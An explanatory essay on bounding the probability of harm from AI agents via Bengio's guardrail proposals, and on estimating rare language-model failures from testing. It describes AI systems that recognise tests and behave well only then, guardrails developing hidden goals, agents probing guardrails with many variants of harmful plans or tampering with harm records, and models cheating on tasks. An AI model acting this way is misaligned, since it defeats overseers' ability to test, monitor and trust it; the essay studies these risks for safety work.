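An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Testers can put a reactor protection system through thousands of similar demands, but an agent may do something it has never done before. As Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, tests of such a system are spot checks. They can reveal a danger but can't rule one out. Real use may differ from the tests, attackers may try things the testers never considered, and the AI may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

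Bengio proposes instead to assess each action just before the agent carries it out. A separate program, the guardrail, calculates an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm and blocks the action if the bound is too high. Bengio and colleagues released the mathematics for this in 2024 and published it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. They took their question from risk management. They asked whether quantities that machine learning can estimate from data can bound the true probability of harm, which nobody knows because the true data-generating process is unknown.

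### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal belongs to a research programme called guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, including Bengio, set out in 2024. They argued that developers of powerful AI should give quantitative safety guarantees, as engineers already do for some safety-critical systems. Their design combines a world model that describes how the world works and what an action might lead to, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. The guarantee may be only probabilistic. Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether the programme can succeed.

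In the paper's version, the world model is a set of theories, each with a posterior weight. A theory is a complete probabilistic model of what the AI observes. The specification is a yes-or-no variable for harm, and every theory gives a probability of harm for each action in each situation. The verifier turns these probabilities into a bound and compares it with a limit. The developer has to supply data that contain information about harm, but not a formal definition of it. The paper leaves the task of supplying those data to future work.

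### A bound that eventually holds

In the easier case, observations are i.i.d. For a proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's predicted probability of harm as the bound. A theory can be picked because either factor is high, as long as the other is not too low.

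Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this bound is never below the true probability of harm. The proof has two steps. First, if there are only countably many theories, all of them different, and the true one has a prior above zero, then the true theory's weight approaches 1 as the data accumulate. From some point on, it outweighs every rival. Second, write w for a theory's weight and h for the harm it predicts, with "true" marking the true theory and "pick" the one the guardrail picked. Then

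w(true) × h(pick) ≥ w(pick) × h(pick) ≥ w(true) × h(true).

The first inequality holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the second because the guardrail picked the largest product. Dividing by w(true) gives h(pick) ≥ h(true).

For the three models of the protection system, the products are 0.000009 for hardware, 0.000009 for maintenance and 0.0001 for software. The rule picks the software model and gives a bound of 0.01. After 500 demands without a failure, the products are about 0.0000091, 0.0000087 and 0.0000007. The hardware model now has the largest product, by a small margin, and the bound drops to 0.00001. If the maintenance model is true, this bound is ten times too low.

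This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the bound only after some unspecified number of observations. That number can be large when theories make similar predictions. Measured by relative entropy, the evidence for the maintenance model over the hardware model grows by only 0.00014 per demand. The maintenance model starts out one-tenth as probable as the hardware model, so at this rate the two become equally probable after about 16,000 demands. An assessor who doesn't know which model is true can't tell whether that point has passed.

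### A bound that holds from the start

An agent's observations are rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next. A theory must then assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and the true theory's weight may never approach 1. For example, two theories might assign different probabilities to one early observation and the same probabilities to everything afterwards. If that observation favoured the false theory, no later data would shift weight back to the true one.

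However, the data are unlikely to push the true theory's weight far below its prior. For any small number δ, the weight has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times the prior. With a prior of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0005.

The proof tracks the inverse of the weight, which is 100 when the weight is 0.01. Suppose the software model is true and has that weight. On the next demand, the system has a 1% chance of failing. A failure would be strong evidence for the software model, raising its weight to about 0.85 and lowering the inverse to 1.18. The other 99% of the time the system works, the weight slips a little, and the inverse rises to 101.0. The average is

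0.01 × 1.18 + 0.99 × 101.0 ≈ 100,

the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale.

Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the weight to the price of a share that offers no expected profit. Suppose the share costs $100 today. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $2,000, an investor could buy it, wait for that price and sell, and the expected proceeds would exceed $100. The chance therefore can't be more than 5%. Inverses of 100 and 2,000 correspond to weights of 0.01 and 0.0005, so a weight that starts at 0.01 has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 0.0005.

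The guardrail uses this to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked higher. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any kept theory predicts. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always kept, so the bound holds for every action at every time.

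| α | Models kept | Bound on the pfd |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Hardware | 0.00001 |
| 0.05 | Hardware and maintenance | 0.0001 |
| 0.005 | All three | 0.01 |

A model that is in the set now may be dropped later, even if it is true. Suppose the software model is true and its prior is 0.01. An α of 0.005 is half that prior, so the theorem guarantees only about a 50% chance that the model stays in the set. To raise that to 95%, α has to be below 0.0005. With α at about that value, the guardrail drops the software model after 300 demands without a failure. A system with a pfd of 0.01 has a 4.9% chance of such a run, which is close to the 5% that the theorem allows.

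An ordinary confidence bound needs about the same number of tests to rule out a pfd of 0.01, but the new bound holds at all times simultaneously. This matters because a guardrail has to check its bound before every action, and with an ordinary confidence bound each extra check adds another chance that the bound is wrong.

Bengio and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't need a set of theories. It is the largest product of weight and predicted harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. With the software model's prior and a δ of 0.05, the bound is 0.0001/0.0005, or 0.2. At a δ of 0.01 it is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

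Both versions require the user to know something about the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true. The user has to choose an α small enough for the least likely theory that the guarantee is meant to cover. This is easy with three models, but harder if the prior halves with every extra bit it takes to write a theory down, a common way to favour simple theories. If the true theory takes 100 bits, a 95% guarantee then needs an α below about 4 × 10⁻³². With an α that small, the set will contain almost every alarming theory of similar length that the data haven't firmly contradicted.

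### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, a standard exercise in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms and learns from the payouts. Each of the ten arms had a random subset of ten features, which the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features paid, and an arm's average payout was one point for each listed feature it had. Each payout also included random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The agent had one theory for each of the 1,024 possible lists and began by giving them equal weight.

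The machine exploded if a single payout exceeded a limit, which the researchers set at the average payout they expected from the best arm. This works out to about 4.1 points. The agent preferred arms with high expected payouts, so pursuing reward made an explosion more likely, much as pursuing profit can conflict with safety. An episode lasted up to 25 turns and ended early if the machine exploded or the guardrail blocked every arm.

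The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold. The first used the true list, which a guardrail wouldn't have in practice. The second averaged over the agent's posterior. The third used the i.i.d. rule, whose assumptions don't hold in this game, and the fourth used the rule based on α.

With a low threshold, the agent almost never died under the cheating guardrail and never died under the averaging guardrail. At a threshold of 10%, it died often even under the cheating guardrail, because small risks add up. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 turns is about 93%. To keep the risk over the whole episode to 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.2% per action. A limit on the next action therefore gives little information about an agent's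 total risk unless the number of actions is also known.

With α close to 1, the α rule rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so deaths and rewards were both low. The i.i.d. rule behaved much like this second case. For values of α in between, the α rule performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

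The theorem's guarantee applies only at the most cautious settings of α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At that value, the set contains all 1,024 theories on the first turn, including the one in which every feature pays. With a threshold of 10%, an arm then passes only if it has at most two features switched on. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms passes, and the game ends before the agent moves. The averaging guardrail would pass arms with up to four features switched on, and about 99% of episodes have at least one such arm.

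Larger values of α often worked better than the theorem guarantees, but when the researchers looked separately at actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, the bound was usually too low with a large α. It was too high mostly for safer actions, where an error only reduces the reward.

The experiment also favoured averaging. The hidden list was equally likely to be any of the 1,024, as the agent's prior assumed, and an average over correct weights is hard to improve on. The case for the worst-case rule is strongest when the weights are wrong, which this experiment didn't test.

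### Whether the truth is in the set

All these results require the true theory to be in the set and to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a fair coin to show what can happen otherwise. Suppose the only theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the theories by 1.5, so the odds never settle. The posterior keeps moving between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

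A set built from data may rarely contain the truth, judging by one study in a neighbouring field. In *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*, Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) tried to recover causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what, from simulated data. They kept a set of candidate graphs for each task. In 80 planned tasks, the set contained the true graph only three times. Broader ways of building the sets raised that to at most six, while the average set grew from about 45 graphs to about 4,300.

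These weren't Bayesian posteriors, and a different method might do better. A false graph can also answer a particular question correctly. Among the tasks Mohsin and colleagues could evaluate, the range of effects predicted by the retained graphs included the true effect about 60% of the time. So a guardrail's bound may hold even when its set leaves out the truth, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

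The requirement that there be countably many theories excludes some ordinary models. If the pfd can be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives every exact value, including the true one, a probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues note that for well-behaved families with a fixed number of parameters, the posterior still concentrates around the true value. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that it may not do so for more complicated families. An analyst can round the pfd to a grid of values, but the true value will then usually lie between two grid points.

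The harm data can mislead the guardrail too. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. If an agent tampers with the records, the data favour the second theory, although the guardrail needs the first to prevent harm.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer, which is a good argument for keeping a set of theories instead of picking the best one. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the set until the recording first fails. If tampering is a harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The protection depends on stopping that attempt, because afterwards the evidence counts against the true theory.

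### Acting and causing harm

A guardrail with a 95% guarantee can be wrong about most of the actions it approves. Suppose the guardrail lets a plant rely on the protection system only if the bound on the system's pfd is below 0.001, α is just under 0.0005, and the software model is true. As long as that model is in the set, the bound is 0.01 and the guardrail refuses. It approves only after the software model has been dropped. The chance of that ever happening is at most 5%, so the guarantee holds even though every approval is a mistake.

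The 5% limits the chance that the guardrail approves the system and is wrong. It doesn't limit the chance that the guardrail is wrong, given that it has approved. Mohsin and colleagues make the same distinction for a system that acts only if every graph it has kept predicts a benefit. They prove that

P(it acts and does no good) ≤ 1 − p + δ,

where p is the probability that the original set contains the true graph, and δ is the allowed chance of discarding that graph later. "Does no good" includes doing harm. They state that this is not a bound on harm given that the system acts.

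We get the probability that an action is harmful by dividing the joint probability that the system acts and causes harm by how often it acts. If the joint probability is at most 5% and the system acts on half of all occasions, up to 10% of its actions could be harmful. If it acts on one occasion in ten, up to half of them could be. A stricter guardrail can therefore allow a larger share of approved actions to be harmful under the same joint bound, although the total amount of harm stays within the same limit. When the original set contains the truth in only 3 of 80 tasks, the joint bound is at least 96%, which makes it almost uninformative.

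A regulator who licenses many systems may care mostly about the joint probability, since it determines how many bad systems enter service. The operator of one approved plant wants the conditional probability, and calculating that requires the prior weights. After 300 demands without a failure, the software model's posterior weight is about 0.0005, so the chance of a mistaken approval is about 1 in 2,000 if the priors are right. An operator who doesn't trust the priors has only the joint guarantee.

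### Six open problems

Bengio and colleagues present their bounds as a starting point and list six problems that someone must solve before a guardrail could use them:

- Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might provide the evidence to limit this overcaution.
- Nobody can calculate exact posteriors over realistic theories. A neural network might learn to approximate them in advance, so that it can answer quickly when the agent proposes an action.
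- The guardrail has to search for the most alarming plausible theory before each action. Drawing samples from a trained network might make the search fast enough.
- A complete theory of the world is too large to work with. Partial explanations might be enough, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.
- People state safety rules in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. The guardrail could keep several formal interpretations of a rule, each with a probability.
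- The learned estimates will contain errors, and the agent may learn to exploit them. The guardrail would need some conservative correction.

Bengio is fairly optimistic about the second problem because more computing power can bring the estimates closer to the exact posterior. The guardrail could therefore improve as AI systems become more powerful, whereas most catastrophic scenarios get worse. But more computing power doesn't bring the posterior itself closer to the truth if the data are uninformative or the true theory is missing.

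Searching for the worst theory is also harder than estimating the posterior, because missing that theory makes the bound too low. If the guardrail draws theories at random according to their weights, it needs about 6,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding one with a weight of 0.0005, the smallest weight that the 95% guarantee needed for the software model. It would have to run this search, or a more efficient one, before every action.

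For a capable agent, the last problem seems the most serious. Suppose the estimator wrongly clears 1 in 10,000 harmful plans. That may be acceptable if it rarely sees harmful plans. But an agent that submits 10,000 different versions of a harmful plan has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, and an agent that learns from each rejection needs fewer attempts. Similarly, a manufacturer who keeps retesting a bad protection system may eventually get a pass by luck. The theorem covers every possible action, including any that an ingenious agent might find, but it assumes exact posteriors, and these errors come from approximating them.

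### From the true probability to the posterior

Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (June 2025) reported the launch of LawZero, a nonprofit through which Bengio is developing what he calls Scientist AI. This system would make predictions without pursuing goals, and could block an agent's riskier actions. Canada and Germany have since jointly committed up to $300 million to LawZero.

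In July 2026, LawZero published a formal safety argument for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). It addresses a danger that the 2024 theorems left out, that the guardrail itself might develop goals and hide risks to further them. The main safeguard is to train the Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities, only on a fixed set of data and never to reward it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. The training data also separate established facts from claims, so that the Predictor treats "somebody wrote that X is true" as evidence about X rather than as an established fact.

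The central result bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Here R measures how rare dangerous Predictors are before training. If all possible Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be 1 in a million.

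The inequality is proved, but the claim that C × R is small is only argued for. To hide a serious danger, a Predictor would have to give many coordinated false answers, and few possible Predictors would do this by chance. Training does not directly reward this pattern, so Bengio and colleagues expect C to be modest. A sceptic can accept the inequality and still doubt that anyone knows C to within a factor of a thousand.

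The new argument also changes what safety means. In 2024 the aim was to bound the probability of harm under the true theory. The 2026 paper uses the posterior to measure harm, so a Predictor counts as safe if its deployment looks safe given the available evidence. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. For the protection system, a perfect Predictor would output the weighted average of 0.000118, even if ageing sensors had raised the true pfd to 0.1 and nothing in the data had revealed it.

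The accuracy argument still holds only if the true model is among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by letting candidate models use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. That makes it much more plausible that the true model is included. But a prior over so many theories must give most of them a tiny weight, which under the 2024 rule would require a tiny α and a very cautious guardrail. Using the posterior average avoids this overcaution but gives up the worst-case guarantee.

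The guardrail's limit has also changed. It now compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it, which allows for cases in which refusing is dangerous too. However, because the comparison is relative, any tenfold increase in the odds counts the same, so raising a risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million counts about as much as raising it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

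The 2026 result doesn't cover harm from a single mistaken prediction, although the 2024 theorems did cover a single harmful action. The 2026 result also doesn't cover harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power, attacks through adversarial queries, or the safety of agents built around the Predictor. The problem of an agent that searches for the guardrail's errors is therefore still open.

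Other researchers have suggested checks from outside the Predictor. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that any proof of safety depends on a model of the world. It proposes using neural networks to suggest proofs and Bayesian inferences, and ordinary software to verify them, since checking a proof is easier than finding one. That would catch errors in the reasoning, including some that an agent might otherwise exploit, but it wouldn't reveal that a theory was missing.

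*AI Safety* (2026) proposes placing the Predictor among several separate controls. In its example, an agent proposes a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a deployment layer compares the forecasts with preset limits before allowing the patch. Other controls then verify the result without relying on the Predictor alone. As with any second protection channel, these controls add less protection the more often they fail in the same cases as the Predictor, and the paper describes them as only "partially independent".

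## Estimating rare failures of AI models from tests, from 2024

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose is still a design, so developers judge AI models largely by testing them before release. Suppose a developer gives a language model 10,000 prompts and finds no harmful reply. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply is 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. That would satisfy a regulator who accepted a failure probability of up to 1 in 1,000 for a reactor protection system, which rarely has to act. But for a model that answers a billion prompts a day, the same bound allows up to 300,000 harmful replies daily.

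The developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one harmful reply a day. That is as many prompts as users send in three days. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, compare a model that is right 99.9% of the time with one that is right 99.999% of the time. Showing at 95% confidence that a model is at least 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is at least 99.999% reliable takes about 300,000. They warn that tight bounds on failures this rare take a prohibitive number of model runs.

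### What is easier about testing a model

Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant computer, but a large AI developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If 10,000 copies each finish a test every ten seconds, 3 billion tests take 35 days. The copies are identical, unlike pumps or cars, which wear at different rates, so a test of one copy is evidence about all of them. The developer can also keep a full record of every test and rescore the tests if somebody finds a better way to recognise failures.

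Agents take longer to test. If a task takes an agent two hours, 3,000 runs without a failure take 6,000 hours, and they only show that the probability of failure is below about 1 in 1,000 per task.

The record also contains probabilities, which no pump test provides. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token before drawing one at random. A developer who can see these probabilities can work out how likely the model was to write a particular reply, even one it never wrote. Most methods for estimating failure rates too low to observe directly depend on these probabilities or on the calculations behind them.

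Because a model's replies are drawn at random, the same prompt can produce both safe and harmful ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it takes only one reply per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get round the models' safety training. They first took one reply per request, generated by taking the most likely token at each step, and then drew 10,000 random replies per request.

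| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two of the models looked equally safe after one reply each, but not after 10,000. The results also make it hard to argue that such a model may have no faults, an argument that helps assessors of simple software.

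### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Wu and Hilton (2024) called the problem low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and much of the recent work follows that paper. They took three small language models and asked how often random text of a given kind would make a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They established these by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and kind of text, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

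Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from an altered distribution q, in which failures are more common, and weights each failure by its probability under the real distribution p relative to q:

P(failure) = average, over x drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) × (1 if x fails, 0 if not).

The same formula works for random replies to a fixed prompt. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 1 time in 100,000. An altered version makes every harmful reply 10,000 times as likely, so it gives one 1 time in 10. Out of 1,000 replies from the altered version, about 100 are harmful. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful reply, so the estimate for the original model is 0.01 harmful replies per 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million replies to find 100 harmful ones.

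Angell and colleagues made their altered versions by shifting the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) towards those typical of unsafe replies. With 500 replies per prompt, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that failure rate, ordinary sampling with 500 replies would find no failure 95% of the time. Outside testers often can't use the method because it needs access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

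Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered version makes only some failures more common. Suppose there are two kinds of harmful reply, each with a probability of 1 in 200,000, and the altered version makes only the first kind more common. In 99.5% of runs, a sample of 1,000 replies contains none of the second kind, and the estimate is half the true value. In the other 0.5%, a reply of the second kind appears with a weight of about 1, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The estimates are right on average, even though nearly every one is wrong. If the second kind made up 99% of the risk, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

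Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). They train the altered model to produce the rare event more often, and keep it closer to the original when a few samples start to dominate the estimate. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. On the smaller model, with 128 samples, 95% of estimates of such rare events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average.

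Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could check, such as particular tokens appearing in the output. An estimate that an agent has a 1 in a billion chance of deleting a customer's database is hard to check. The models they tested are also tiny by current standards, because measuring the spread of the estimates takes so many runs.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a separate model. It samples only from the original model but spends more of the sampling budget on half-written replies that seem to be heading towards the failure. The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes mixing a model with an unsafe one and extrapolating back to the original. A commenter objected that if the unsafe model learns to say "numbskull" but not "buffoon", the extrapolation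 will miss the second insult, which is another case of under-coverage.

### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a failure only if it finds inputs that cause it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs is too large to search thoroughly, and that a good method should work without a failing input. Wu and Hilton give an example where this is clearly possible. If a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, we can estimate the probability of a chosen output by treating the outputs as random, even though we can't find an input that produces it.

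Their main attempt at such a method records the model's final activations on 65,536 inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts in every possible way, which produces 4.3 billion artificial cases. Recombining them is valid if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The method did better than ordinary sampling and worse than importance sampling.

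In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the recombination method tends to overestimate rare events, while importance sampling often finds no failing input and returns zero. They also objected that Wu and Hilton scored the methods only after adjusting each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

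Their own method breaks a rare event into steps, so that a probability of 1 in a billion becomes, for example, nine steps that each have a probability of 1 in 10. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did better than the recombination method on two of three small models and about the same on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Anyone who wants an upper bound has reason to prefer overestimates, but a tendency to overestimate doesn't provide a confidence level for that bound.

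### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, starts instead from a prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A prompt that has never produced the behaviour may have a p of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion, so even a test with no failures contains information about how close the model came to failing.

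They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Extending the line gives the score that 1 prompt in 100,000 should exceed. The forecast divides −ln p by the same factor for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose 1 in 100 test prompts has a p above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast assumes that it keeps falling by a third with each further tenfold increase.

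| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on four models with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations, 72% were. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more than that.

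The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time, so the forecasts are best estimates that lean towards caution, rather than 95% upper bounds. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They tested the line over at most three orders of magnitude, but a developer who goes from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones has to extend it over six.

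Like a bank that fits a curve to its largest losses, the developer assumes that the far tail continues the pattern of the near tail. Jones and colleagues generated their test and deployment prompts in the same way. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on toxic prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, and scored each prompt by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

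They trace the error to three causes. First, random variation in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up. Second, the tail may curve away from the line in either direction. Third, the test may miss a rare, risky kind of prompt, which always pushes the forecast down. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test of 44 such prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

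If ordinary prompts carry no information about a kind of prompt that the test doesn't contain, no forecaster can predict scores on that kind. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model until its worst scores follow the line. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and about 3 on the real toxic prompts. But a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When they left out a safeguard against this, the forecast error fell by nearly nine-tenths, while the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

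### Prompts that people will send

All these estimates apply only to the prompts, or kinds of prompt, in the test. Rewording a prompt can change the risk greatly. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the target. They estimated that Phi-4 had a 5 in a trillion chance of replying harmfully to one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but a 1.5 in 1,000 chance with one rewording. The first number is too small to confirm by sampling, but ordinary sampling did confirm that the rewordings estimated to be riskiest produced harmful replies sooner.

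OpenAI tries to match its tests to real use by replaying earlier users' conversations with a new model before release, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a study of GPT-5.4 in which the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This helps in deciding what to fix before release, but it does not bound the failure rate. Even a million replayed conversations without a failure would only support an upper bound of 3 in a million.

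Old conversations also come from people who were using the old model, and they may ask a more capable one to do things they never tried before. A developer can raise the bound to allow for this by treating untested kinds of use like an assessor's doubt and assuming the model always fails on them. If those uses make up 1% of future use, a bound of 3 in 10,000 rises to about 1 in 100, and extra tests of the old kinds hardly lower it.

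To do better, the developer needs some evidence about the new kinds. Knowing that the old and new prompts are statistically similar isn't enough. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be arbitrarily close in relative entropy or Wasserstein distance and still differ enormously in their worst case once the deployment is large enough.

Attackers are a harder problem because a prompt that makes up 1 in a billion of ordinary use may make up most of an attacker's prompts once the attacker learns that it works. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that assessors of robots and driverless cars treat some human behaviour as hostile and assume the worst case within reasonable limits. Nobody knows how to set those limits for a chatbot that accepts any text.

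### Updates

Zero-failure testing also assumes that the model stays the same. Suppose a developer updates a model 50 times a year and runs 10,000 clean tests on each version. The bound for each version is 3 in 10,000. Pooling all 500,000 tests would lower the bound to 3 in 500,000, but only if the updates didn't change the failure rate.

In one version of Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiment, a small training update moved the model's output distribution by a relative entropy of only 0.00046, yet it cut the highest chance of leaking a password by a factor of about 400 on average. An update that raised this chance could be just as hard to see in ordinary replies.

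The old model's record can therefore be a poor guide to the new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports 11 comparisons in which the rate of some misbehaviour changed by more than a factor of 1.5. In 8 of them, the simulation came closer to the new rate than the old model's record did. Retesting after every update is an accepted remedy, and test runs are cheap enough to make it practical. An agent's developer also has to retest when the agent's tools change, and other companies may change those tools without notice.

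### Deciding what counts as a failure

People can't read a million replies, so another language model usually judges them. Suppose this judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A million replies then produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most 10 real failures, few enough for people to check by hand. Failures the judge misses take more work to find. To show with 95% confidence that they make up less than 1 in 100,000 of the replies the judge passed, people would have to read about 300,000 of those replies and find no failures. They would also have to recognise failures themselves, which is difficult when a reply is a long program or a plan.

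A narrow scoring rule can miss a large share of failures. Schwarzer and Niekum scored leaks by the first token of the reply, because that token's probability is quick to calculate. When they checked 8,064 longer replies from one untrained model, they found that it had leaked the password in 388. The rule would have missed 170 of those leaks (44%), because they came only after the first token.

Experts can also disagree about how to score a run that they have read. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. More runs wouldn't narrow that range, because it comes from a choice about scoring. A developer can at least publish the result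 under each scoring rule and use the least favourable result as the bound.

### A model that recognises the test

Given the same inputs, reactor protection software behaves the same way in a real emergency as in a simulated one, but a language model may notice that a scenario looks artificial and behave differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness (how often a model showed signs of recognising a test) rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run.

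If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the tests it recognises provide no evidence about real use. If it recognises 20.6% of 10,000 tests at random, about 7,900 useful ones remain, and the bound rises only from 3 to 3.8 in 10,000. But recognition is unlikely to be random. The scenarios that give a model the best opportunity to do serious harm may also look the most like tests. In that case, the remaining 7,900 tests provide little evidence about the failures that matter most. The model may also recognise a test without showing it.

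In the worst case, a model recognises every test and passes them all, however dangerous it is. Running more tests can't distinguish it from a safe model, just as Salako and Zhao's assessor could not distinguish a good system from one whose tests all had the same outcome.

Replayed conversations help because they come from real use and so look like it. OpenAI found that models suspected a test in replayed conversations about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests. The method is harder to apply to dangerous situations that have never occurred, because there are no conversations to replay. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe over a range of inputs broad enough to include any that the model might receive after release. Their methods have so far worked only on single-token outputs of small models. There is no accepted fix for when the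 assumption that tests resemble real use fails.

### Whether safeguards multiply

A developer who can't show that the model is safe enough may add safeguards, such as a filter on prompts and another on replies. If the model and the two filters each miss 1 harmful request in 100, and they fail independently, 1 in a million gets through. Without assuming independence, the developer can guarantee only that at most 1 in 100 gets through, which is the Fréchet limit.

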